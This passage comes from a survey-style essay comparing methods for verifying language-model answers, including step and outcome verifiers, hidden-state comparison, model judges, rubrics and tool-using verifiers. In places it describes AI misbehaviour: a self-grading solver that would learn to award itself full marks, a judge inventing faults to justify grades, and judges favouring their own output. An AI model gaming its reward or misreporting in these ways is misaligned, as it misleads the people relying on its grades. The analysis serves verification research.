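Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of verifier on VersaPRM's data, scoring either whole answers or steps, with or without a critique. In mathematics, with human step labels, they confirmed earlier findings that step scores beat outcome scores and that critiques help. Across 14 fields, however, step scores were no better than outcome scores, step-by-step critiques fell behind, and critiques of the whole answer gave the most reliable gains. Verifiers that return only a score performed much worse when trained on one field instead of all 14. Generative verifiers performed only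 slightly worse, presumably because they rely more on the underlying model's existing knowledge.

One reason for the change is the length of solutions. A step verifier with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each good step accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 36% of correct fifty-step ones. Some solutions also contain a mistake that the solver later corrects. These made up 15.3% of the cases in a mathematics benchmark with human step labels, and step verifiers handled them badly because their training treats everything after the first error as wrong. Such a solution has the right answer but at least one wrong step, so whether it should pass depends on the specification.

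Label quality also matters. Outcome labels came from the answer key, but a model guessed the step labels and, by Zeng and colleagues' estimate, mislabeled about a quarter of solutions. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted human step labels in mathematics, the verifier that scored steps without a critique deteriorated quickly. Their comparison is therefore better evidence against model-generated step labels than against step labels in general.

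Accurate step labels are hard to get outside mathematics. *SCI-PRM* (2026) notes that there is little work on step verifiers for biomedicine, chemistry and earth science. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that, even within mathematics, existing step verifiers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

### A broad verifier on a specialized task

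Training on many fields does not remove the problem, as *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found with written protocols for biology experiments. A step can be sensible by itself but wrong because an earlier step has not prepared for it. Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, BioPRM, on protocols with inserted errors and tested it on 2,649 others. They also tested VersaPRM and Med-PRM, a step verifier for medical reasoning. Their figures for whole protocols give the following rates.

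| Verifier | Training field | TPR | TNR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VersaPRM | 14 academic categories | 22.2% | 87.0% | 0.09 |
| Med-PRM, original form | Medicine | 96.4% | 6.1% | 0.02 |
| BioPRM | Biology protocols | 90.6% | 79.6% | 0.70 |

VersaPRM rejected most protocols, good or bad, and Med-PRM accepted nearly all of them. Shao and colleagues prompted general models to act as judges without training them for the task, and the best reached a discrimination of 0.41.

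Some of BioPRM's lead may come from its threshold, which Shao and colleagues tuned on similar protocols. But it also led on average precision, which measures how well the scores rank bad protocols above good ones and does not depend on a threshold. BioPRM scored 93.5% and VersaPRM 60.8%, while random scores would get about 49%. A more serious reservation is that BioPRM was trained and tested on the same kind of artificial error. Mistakes that scientists or models make when writing protocols may look different.

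### Gains that stop at the training questions

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used a verifier's scores to train a solver and tested whether success on one task is a reason to trust the verifier on another. The solver was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that can read images. The verifier was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model used without further training, so the study is more about relying on past success than about trained verifiers.

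For each question, the solver wrote four answers and the verifier scored them without seeing the answer key. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the solver more likely to produce the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one. Lin used this procedure on MathVista, which has mathematics problems with pictures, and on MMMU, which has illustrated questions from 30 subjects. Lin held some questions out of training.

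| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, used in training | 65.4% | 75.0% | +9.6 |
| MathVista, held out | 65.0% | 73.0% | +8.0 |
| MMMU, used in training | 49.5% | 53.3% | +3.8 |
| MMMU, held out | 51.4% | 50.6% | −0.8 |

A loss of 0.8 points on 200 held-out MMMU questions is less than two questions and means little by itself. But two more runs with different random seeds also ended below the starting accuracy. Averaged over six solver-verifier pairs, accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the training questions and fell by 1.4 points on the held-out ones. Two of the six pairs improved slightly on the held-out questions.

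On the training questions alone, the solver appeared to improve in both benchmarks. It had practiced on those questions, and becoming more likely to repeat a right answer raises its score even if nothing it learned applies to other questions.

Lin also ran the training with responses ranked by the answer key, as a perfect verifier would rank them. The average gain on MMMU was 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 on the held-out ones. Most of the apparent progress would therefore not have carried over even with a perfect verifier. The verifier's mistakes account for a further loss of about 2.2 points, enough to turn the small gain into a small decline.

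Many of these mistakes were hard to avoid because the procedure required a preferred answer even when all four answers were wrong, which happened on 42% of the MMMU questions for Qwen3-VL-4B. Overall, the preferred answer was right only 41% of the time. In 12% of the pairs, the verifier ranked a wrong answer above a right one, which pushes the solver toward the wrong answer.

Lin describes the two sources of failure as angles between directions of change in the solver. Let F be the cosine of the angle between the change the verifier causes and the change that correct rankings would cause on the training questions. Let T be the cosine of the angle between that correct change and the one that would help on held-out questions. The cosine between what the verifier causes and what would help is then at least

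F·T − √(1 − F²)·√(1 − T²).

This is positive whenever the two angles add up to less than 90°, and a small enough update must then help by this measure. On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, so the angles added up to about 79°. For one MMMU pair, with Qwen3-VL-8B as solver and Gemini 2.5 Pro as verifier, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31. The angles added up to about 140°, so improvement was not guaranteed. The measured cosine was −0.13, whereas correct rankings would have given a cosine of 0.31.

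Computing F and T requires correct labels for both sets of questions, so the test can't be run on a task without an answer key. Lin's remedy, which doesn't need a key, keeps only the pairs whose preferred answer the verifier scored at 0.9 or higher. This changed the average held-out result on MMMU from −1.4 to +1.0 points. The remedy works only if the verifier's confidence still predicts correctness on the new task, and checking that also requires some labeled answers.

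### Comparing internal states with past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, try to reach further by ignoring the text of the answer. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. CLUE records these states just before the model starts its reasoning and just after it finishes, and subtracts the first set from the second:

Δh = h_end − h_start.

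CLUE involves no training in the usual sense. It takes past attempts with known labels and computes the average Δh of the successes and the average Δh of the failures. For a new attempt, it measures the distance to each average at every layer and takes the mean over the layers. It predicts "correct" if the attempt is closer to the success average. To rank several attempts, it uses only the distance to the success average.

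The averages came from 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to older competition problems. A program had labeled the solutions using the answer key. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, CLUE accepted 72.9% of a small model's correct solutions and rejected 87.4% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 0.60. A vote among the 16 solutions CLUE ranked highest solved 21 problems, compared with 17 for a vote among all 64. With a stronger solver, the discrimination was 0.41, mainly because CLUE rejected only about half of the wrong solutions.

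Liang and colleagues then used the mathematics averages on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A vote among CLUE's 16 top-ranked solutions matched the ordinary majority vote for one solver and beat it by 3.0 and 1.5 points for the other two. Submitting only the top-ranked solution did worse than the majority vote for two of the three solvers. Some of the signal carries over from mathematics to science, but not enough to rely on CLUE's top-ranked solution alone.

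Liang and colleagues built new averages for a set of questions that included law, finance and the humanities, using solutions to 5,000 of those questions. GPT-4o labeled the solutions by comparing them with reference answers. CLUE's verdicts on the smaller solver's attempts were 60.4% accurate. The test apparently contained 1,263 correct and 2,737 wrong solutions, in which case a verifier that rejected everything would have been 68.4% accurate. For a larger solver, CLUE was 59.2% accurate, compared with about 56% for rejecting everything. These results weakly support their claim that CLUE works as a general-purpose verifier.

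CLUE also needs a model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually provide. It worked poorly with models trained only to imitate good solutions, perhaps because their training never included wrong ones. To use CLUE for the refund agent, a shop would have to collect runs labeled by whether they followed its policy, and would probably need new labels when the policy changed.

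## Models judging answers directly

A general model used as a verifier, which researchers call a judge, doesn't need labeled runs. The shop could paste its refund policy and the agent's whole transcript into a prompt and ask whether the agent handled the refund correctly. If the policy changed, the shop could paste in the new one. Like a generative verifier, a judge usually reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, but it has had no training on examples of the task. It relies only on its prompt and general knowledge, so a judge that never sees the policy would have to guess it, as the coding agent had to guess an airline's baggage allowance.

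In the tests by Stechly and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct graph colorings. Two larger studies have since examined what affects a judge's error rates.

### Judging one's own answers, a sibling's or a stranger's

Lu and colleagues compared 21 models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. All were "post-trained", meaning that after learning to predict text they were trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Each model both solved nine sets of problems and judged answers to them. When judging, it received a problem and a candidate answer, reasoned step by step, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". They averaged the results separately for models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families.

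Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's success rate. It was smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or a sibling model. Accuracy alone would have hidden this, because most of a strong solver's answers are right, so a judge that accepts nearly all of them is usually right too.

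One possible reason is that strong models already check their work while solving, so they may have corrected most of the mistakes they can notice. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' output for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from counting phrases in four model families, and a model can write "let me check" without finding anything.

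Another possible reason is that judges favor solutions that resemble their own. To test this, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its content and measured the similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. Across 108 pairs of solver and judge from different model families, judges accepted more wrong answers and gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar. In 24 pairs from the same family, judges also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, but the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

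However, the averages do not isolate a bias toward familiar answers, because the solver's strength changes too. When a strong model judges other families instead of itself, many of the solvers are weaker, which leaves more room for improvement. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 for every solver. If the solver succeeds 40% of the time, 60% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 20 points. If the solver succeeds 90% of the time, 95% are correct, a gain of only 5 points. Self-judgment would therefore look least useful for the strongest models even without any bias. This doesn't explain why they accepted more of their own wrong answers, but a strong solver's mistakes may be harder to spot. A cleaner test would give one solver's answers to several equally capable judges, including the solver itself.

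Lu and colleagues found that post-training made the models in both Qwen families better solvers and reduced what they gained from judging themselves. The same difficulty makes that reduction hard to interpret. Post-training also made the models more useful as judges of other families, and this result is easier to interpret because the models before and after post-training judged largely the same solvers.

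### Tasks that suit a judge

The gains from judging also depended on the task. They were larger on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and AIME, and on two kinds of logic puzzle, sudoku and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. They were smaller on matrix multiplication and on questions about common sense, natural science and social science.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. A sudoku or 3SAT solution takes far less effort to check than to find, but checking a matrix product doesn't reduce the work comparably. Checking a claim about chemistry or economics takes essentially the same knowledge as answering the question, so a model that lacks a fact as a solver also lacks it as a judge. By this reasoning, a judge should do better at the refund task when its prompt includes the policy,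 because it can compare the transcript with a stated rule and doesn't have to know the rule already.

Tasks that were easy to solve also tended to be easy to judge. Models generally gained more from judging other models' answers on these tasks, but gains from self-judgment did not follow this pattern. AIME did not fit the trend, possibly because some of the models had seen similar problems in training.

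### Hard problems and strong solvers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the difficulty of the problem from the strength of the solver and the judge. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge, and reasoning about texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. The judges, who did not see the answer key, then read eight of each solver's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

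Judges accepted more of the correct answers (a higher TPR) as problems became easier, while the TNR showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues suggest, based on individual cases, that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the judge is more likely to get the answer wrong and then reject a correct one because it differs.

The solver's strength mainly affected the TNR. Strong solvers fail on harder problems than weak ones do, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the TNR only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per solver for each problem. The steep fall in TNR that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this experiment. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Its discrimination on Qwen3-32B's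 answers would have been at most 0.17 even if it had accepted every correct one. The TPR was above 0.7 for most pairs and rose slightly with stronger solvers.

This may be because weak and strong solvers make different kinds of errors. In the cases Zhou and colleagues examined, weak solvers contradicted themselves, which the judge could detect. A strong solver might omit one case at the start of a counting problem and then count the rest correctly. Each later step follows from the one before, so a judge checking for inconsistencies finds none. To catch the mistake, it would have to identify the missing case itself. This explanation is based on selected examples, and the researchers did not count how often each kind of error occurred.

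A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where judges' balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65, equivalent to a discrimination of 0.30. On hard problems in the other two fields, it barely rose with solving ability, and in text reasoning the judges did worse than chance. On easy problems, judges whose own success rate was around 90% improved sharply with small further gains in ability.

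These patterns affect how much a judge can improve a solver's results by filtering its attempts. With GPT-4o as judge, weak to medium solvers benefited most. On one group of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. The strongest solvers gained much less, because GPT-4o missed more of their errors.

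Replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, made little difference with strong solvers or on very easy or very hard problems, and neither judge helped much in those conditions. Both judges caught fewer than half of the errors in Qwen2.5-72B's text-reasoning answers, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more than GPT-4o.

All these models are well behind current ones, so the rates are out of date. The relationship between solver and judge is likely to hold for longer, since better solvers can make subtler mistakes, which are harder for judges to find. But Zhou and colleagues found that extended reasoning helped judges and changed how the TNR behaved, so the relationship may not fully hold for today's reasoning models.

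### Getting more from the same judge

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a judge without training it or choosing a stronger one. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out long tasks by typing commands. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one run from the agents on the public leaderboard had succeeded, so a perfect judge could nearly complete the benchmark by choosing among existing runs.

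The judge reads the task and two runs, A and B, and scores each of them. An ordinary judge's score is the number it writes down. With long, similar runs, that number is often the same for both, and such ties occurred in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues changed the scoring in three steps:

1. They use the probabilities behind the score. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each possible token. The method multiplies the value of each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. It also uses a scale of 20 levels, represented by letters, because a finer scale captures smaller differences.
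2. They repeat the scoring and take the average, which reduces random variation.
3. They replace the single question of whether the run is correct with narrower criteria and average the scores. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the run meets all the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

For C criteria, K repetitions and G score levels, the score of a run is

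R = (1/(C·K))·Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g)·φ(v_g),

where p(v_g) is the probability of score token v_g for that criterion and repetition, and φ(v_g) is the number the token stands for. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 5, a judge gives one run a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4. It gives another run 55% and 45%. An ordinary judge would write 5 for both, but the averages are 4.70 and 4.55.

To measure the effect of each step, the researchers paired successful runs with failed ones and counted how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the successful run the higher score. Increasing the number of score tokens in the calculation from 1 to 20 raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and increasing the repetitions from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. These gains are all modest, and repetition cannot correct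 a mistake that the judge makes every time.

In one example of what the finer scores add, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. In the failed run, it never checked the new query against the real database. Gemini's assessment mentioned this difference but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini score the pair 100 times with each method.

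| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Probability-weighted score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Probability-weighted score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge chose the successful run whenever it did not declare a tie. If its ties had been settled by coin toss, it would have chosen the successful run about 56 times, compared with 77 for the new scoring. However, the new scoring also chose the wrong run in some cases where the ordinary judge had declared a tie.

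Comparing every pair of runs takes a lot of compute when there are many runs, so Kwok and colleagues use a kind of tournament. They arrange the runs in a random circle and have the judge compare neighbors. Each run appears once as A and once as B, which offsets any bias the judge has toward one position. The k best runs then become pivots, and the judge compares every run with each pivot. For N runs, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 runs and 3 pivots, that is 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for all pairs. With five runs there are only ten pairs, so there are few comparisons to save.

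Each comparison gives run i a fraction of a win over run j, equal to

1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))),

after scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1. A single comparison is therefore worth at least 0.27 and at most 0.73 of a win. The system submits the run with the highest average.

The table compares the results on two coding benchmarks with the average success of the individual runs and with a perfect selector.

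| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average run | Judge's choice | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Five runs of GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One run each of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The judge achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench, a gain of about three of the 89 tasks. It achieved 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where the patches it chose solved seven more of the 500 tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 did alone. That difference is small, given that OpenAI found about 82 seriously flawed tasks in the benchmark. An earlier post by Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reports a somewhat larger gain on Terminal-Bench, from 81.8% to 86.4%, when choosing among five runs of Claude Opus 4.6.

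Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in all these coding tests, so they do not show that a model can choose well among its own attempts. But an older, cheaper model did improve a much stronger solver's results. The improvement was small, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found about strong solvers.

The method also worked outside coding. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, choosing among five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%. In another test, a general model judged which robot in a pair of videos had made more progress. It was right 70.8% of the time with written scores and 87.4% with the new scoring. The best model trained specifically to score robots reached 81.4%, though it was also smaller.

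Kwok and colleagues also propose using the score to monitor agents as they work. In 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs, later steps generally received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But scores also tended to rise in failed runs, where the correlation was 0.77, so a rising score is weak evidence that an agent will succeed. The score's level may be more informative than its trend. In one example, the score stayed low throughout a run in which the agent filled the disk with an unnecessary package.

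### Training the judge and the solver together

Another approach is to train a model to judge and then train the solver to apply the same scrutiny to itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. An answer key is little help with a proof, because the problem usually states the conclusion and only the argument can be wrong. Training involves three models:

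1. A judge learns to read a proof, report its faults and grade it against a rubric.
2. A second judge, the "meta-verifier", checks whether the faults in the first judge's report are real.
3. A solver learns to write proofs, with the first judge's grade as its reward. It also learns to criticize and grade its own proofs and to repair the faults it finds.

The second judge addresses a weakness in training a judge on grades alone. Such a judge could correctly give a bad proof a low grade but justify the grade with an invented fault. It would score well in training, but a solver following its criticism would try to fix the wrong step.

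Self-grading has a similar weakness, because a solver rewarded for giving itself higher grades would learn to give every proof full marks. Its reward has to depend on the accuracy of its grades, as measured against the trained judge. After training, the solver can review and revise a proof several times without a reference solution.

The resulting system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and performed strongly on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. This result is more encouraging for self-judgment than the one Lu and colleagues obtained, but their models judged themselves without training for that role, while DeepSeek's solver learned from a separate judge in a field where experts largely agree on what counts as a valid proof. The solver also learns to overlook the errors that judge overlooks. If both judges miss a certain kind of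 gap, a proof with that gap can earn full reward.

### Preferring one's own work to better work

Unlike proofs, much real work has no agreed standard for judging it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on self-preference bias, the tendency of models to favor their own output when they act as judges. For example, a model choosing between its own research report and a better one by a person would submit the worse report if it preferred its own.

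That choice could come from a bias toward familiar work or from a lack of skill. A model that cannot tell which findings matter will write a weaker report, and may not see why a report that includes them is better. It would then undervalue the human work even if it didn't know which report was its own. To help separate the two explanations, the model could compare the human work with an equally flawed report by a different model. Familiarity would be the likely cause if the model no longer preferred the worse report. If it still did, a judge from another family with the same weakness would probably make the same choice.

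## General written rules for auditing reasoning

A judge's prompt can also include instructions on which kinds of mistake to look for. Instructions that mention no particular subject can stay the same from task to task. A program can apply the general rules of formal logic mechanically, but rules in ordinary language, such as "a step must not contradict an earlier one", require a language model to decide what they mean in each case.

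### Three rules for every step

In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues (2024) checked reasoning one step at a time against three rules, using the same prompts for every kind of problem.

- The step must be relevant. The model reads the problem and the earlier steps and decides whether the new step adds anything that helps.
- Its arithmetic must be right. The model copies out each calculation, and a program works out the result and compares the two.
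- It must be consistent. The model looks for contradictions between the new step and the earlier ones.

For each rule, the model judges a step several times, and the share of passes becomes the step's score s. The score of a whole solution with n steps is the geometric mean

v = (s_1·s_2·…·s_n)^(1/n).

The total is a weighted average of the scores,

V = Σ w_i·v_i / Σ w_i.

Each rule has a weight of 1. A fourth score, with a weight of 2, comes from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. This score favors solutions to which the model assigns a higher probability.

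A medical question from a training set by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, shows what such rules can find. A patient who weighs 65 kg has too much acid in the blood, with a "base deficit" of 40. How much bicarbonate should the patient receive in the first four hours? Consider this flawed answer:

1. The amount needed is the base deficit times the weight times 0.3, or 40 × 65 × 0.3.
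2. 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 870 units.
3. The patient should therefore receive 870 units in the first four hours.

All three steps are relevant, and none contradicts another. But the program calculates 780 instead of 870, so step 2 fails the arithmetic check. Suppose the step still passes one time in ten because the model sometimes copies the calculation wrongly. The arithmetic score is then (1 × 0.1 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.46. If the other two rules each give 1, the average without perplexity is 0.82.

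With 780 in place of 870, the answer gets a perfect score on all three rules but is still wrong. The formula gives the total deficit, and doctors normally correct only part of it at first because correcting it too quickly can cause harm. The reference answer is about 150 units. No earlier step mentions partial correction, so step 3 contradicts nothing. A judge with medical knowledge might still object, but none of the three rules requires it to.

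Vacareanu and colleagues used Falcon-40B, an open model from 2023, both to solve problems and to judge the solutions. A randomly chosen Falcon solution to a GSM8K problem was right only 29% of the time, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. For each problem in nine problem sets, the model wrote 40 solutions and the method submitted the highest-scoring one. The table gives average accuracy for three groups of problem sets. The arithmetic rule applied only to the math problems.

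| Problems | Random solution | Lowest perplexity | Rules only | Rules and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems (3 sets) | 36.4% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 54.9% |
| Common sense and dates (4 sets) | 54.6% | 58.1% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| Coin flips and last letters (2 sets) | 37.2% | 58.9% | 34.6% | 52.8% |

Across all nine sets, the full method beat a random choice by 12.6 points but beat choosing the lowest-perplexity solution by only 1.4, so most of the gain was possible without any rules. The rules alone helped considerably in math, less with common sense, and not at all in the last group.

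That group included questions about whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. The relevance check gave lower scores to steps noting that someone had not flipped the coin, although the solver has to account for every person. Applying even a general rule like "be relevant" requires understanding the task.

Eight annotators also checked a sample of the solutions by hand. Fewer than 2% of the errors they marked fell outside the three rules, but the rules may cover less than this figure suggests. The annotators checked consistency by looking for contradictions and for conclusions that didn't follow from their assumptions, while the model was prompted to look only for contradictions. The sample consisted of school math, common sense and coin flip problems, which require little specialist knowledge. Falcon's verdicts on relevance and consistency agreed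 only weakly with those of the annotators, who often disagreed among themselves.

### Adding tools to the rules

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *VerifiAgent*, combine general rules with tools that can bring in outside information. VerifiAgent is a general model with a fixed prompt, and it checks an answer as follows:

1. It lists the problem's known conditions and its goal, and splits the answer into explicit steps.
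2. It checks whether the answer is complete, meaning that it covers every part of the question and reaches a clear result. It also checks whether each step follows from the one before.
3. It chooses a tool suited to the problem, works out its own solution with it, and compares the two. It can use a Python interpreter for calculations, a search engine for facts and a symbolic solver for logic.
4. It returns "correct" or "incorrect". If it rejects the answer, it also gives a reason and suggests a revision.

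The model chose tools sensibly. It used Python for 98.6% of the problems in MATH, the solver for every logic puzzle in ProverQA, and the search engine for every question in StrategyQA, which tests common sense and factual knowledge.

Han and colleagues removed the general checks (items 1 and 2) or the tools to find out what each part contributes. GPT-4o was both solver and verifier, and the table shows the share of its verdicts that were right.

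| Verifier | MATH | ProverQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to check the answer | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| General checks only | 75% | 74% | 78% |
| Tools only | 79% | 74% | 83% |
| General checks and tools | 85% | 77% | 84% |

The general checks did no better by themselves than asking GPT-4o whether the answer was right. But they helped when combined with tools, especially on MATH, perhaps because a list of conditions and steps makes it easier to write the correct program.

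GPT-4o solved 69.4% of the MATH problems, so the reported figures imply that the general checks alone rejected only about a quarter of its wrong answers, tools alone about two fifths, and the full system about two thirds. The general checks alone accepted 98% of correct answers, and the full system accepted 92%.

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o keep trying until VerifiAgent accepted an answer. This raised success on MATH from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 attempts, about the same success as a majority vote among ten answers. With the stronger o3-mini as the solver and GPT-4o still as the verifier, success rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%, while a majority vote reached 91.1%. As in the studies of judges, the verifier helped less when the solver was stronger.

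Telling the solver why its answer was rejected also helped. When it retried the rejected MATH problems with that explanation, overall success reached 74.9%, compared with 69.7% without it. Stechly and colleagues had found little benefit from detailed feedback outside Blocksworld.

VerifiAgent would have trouble with the refund because none of its three tools can read the order database, and a search engine will not find an internal policy. Its general checks might still reveal that the shop's agent had ignored part of the customer's request. Han and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of task will need more tools. Zhang and colleagues' Veritas also uses a library of rules for particular domains.

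### Criteria written for each question

A model can write new criteria for each question instead of applying fixed rules. The instruction to write the criteria is general, but the knowledge in them must come from another source.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether a judge is better at picking the best response to a request when it writes its own criteria, which the paper calls principles. With self-written principles, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9% on difficult chat requests and from 56.0% to 55.6% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% on the chat requests but did not improve on the instruction-following test.

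The researchers then kept only those of GPT-4o's principles that had led to the right choice. With these, both models beat their original accuracy on both tests by 1.2 to 8.9 points. This shows that helpful principles exist, but not that a model can recognize them, because the filter apparently used the right choices for the same test questions.

Liu and colleagues, who worked at DeepSeek, therefore trained a judge to write better principles. They call the method self-principled critique tuning:

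1. The judge reads a request and several responses. It writes principles, criticizes the responses in light of them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers discard attempts that give the highest score to the wrong response, as well as requests that the judge always gets right. They train the judge to imitate the remaining attempts.
3. Reinforcement learning follows. An attempt earns +1 if the highest score goes to the response labeled best, and −1 otherwise.

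The judge learns to write whatever principles lead to the labeled verdict. Nobody writes the principles for it or grades the ones it writes, so the standard comes from the people or systems that supplied the labels.

The trained judge, a version of Gemma-2-27B, averaged 69.9% over four sets of comparisons, or 67.5% when it did not write principles. An ordinary judge built on the same model averaged 67.8%, and GPT-4o averaged 71.3%. Writing 32 sets of principles per request and adding up the resulting scores raised the trained judge's average to 71.0%. The average rose to 72.8% when another trained model selected the better half of these judgments.

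The gains varied with the kind of comparison. On a set that tests whether responses are correct, the new judge scored 59.8% with a single judgment, while a conventional reward model that Liu and colleagues also built on Gemma-2-27B scored 66.7%. On another set, the reward model did much worse than the new judge.

Gunjal and colleagues use rubrics to train solvers. For each question, a model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric, with an average of 7.5 items. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine and o3-mini those for science. A judge then decides whether an answer satisfies each item. If c_j is 1 for a satisfied item and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the item's weight, the reward is

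r = Σ w_j·c_j / Σ w_j.

The weights are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. The judge can also read the whole rubric and give a single rating, which worked better overall.

The rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven items. The flawed answer, with its arithmetic corrected, satisfies the essential item on using the formula and arguably an important one on showing the calculation. It fails the essential item requiring a dose of about 150 units. It also does not explain why the first dose should be partial, warn about rapid correction, interpret the base deficit or mention all the patient's blood values. Its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, compared with a perfect score under the three general rules.

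The rubric exposes the error because the reference answer included the figure of 150. For this item, the rubric works much like an answer key, so if the reference were wrong, the rubric would probably be wrong too.

To test how much the source of the rubric matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small solver, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, then tested it on 1,000 others using rubrics written by physicians. Each row of the table shows a different source of reward during training.

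| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer, and about four points worse when it did not. Even the rubrics written without a reference answer were much more useful than an overall rating. The strength of the model that wrote the rubrics made little difference. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

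Some of this advantage may come from the test, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. A solver that learns to cover many separate points should do well on it. In the main experiments, rubrics improved on the judge's overall rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a single generic rubric for every question, with items such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". It did worse than the question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. This is the most direct evidence here that fixed general criteria are a poor substitute for question-specific ones.

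Rubrics can also be useful when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in math even if it leads to the right answer. It also cites work in which using answer checks for some questions and rubrics for others gave better results than using either alone.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Online services use safety classifiers to decide whether a message breaks their rules. A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of labeled messages but not on the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the forbidden messages have in common, so it must be retrained when the policy changes.

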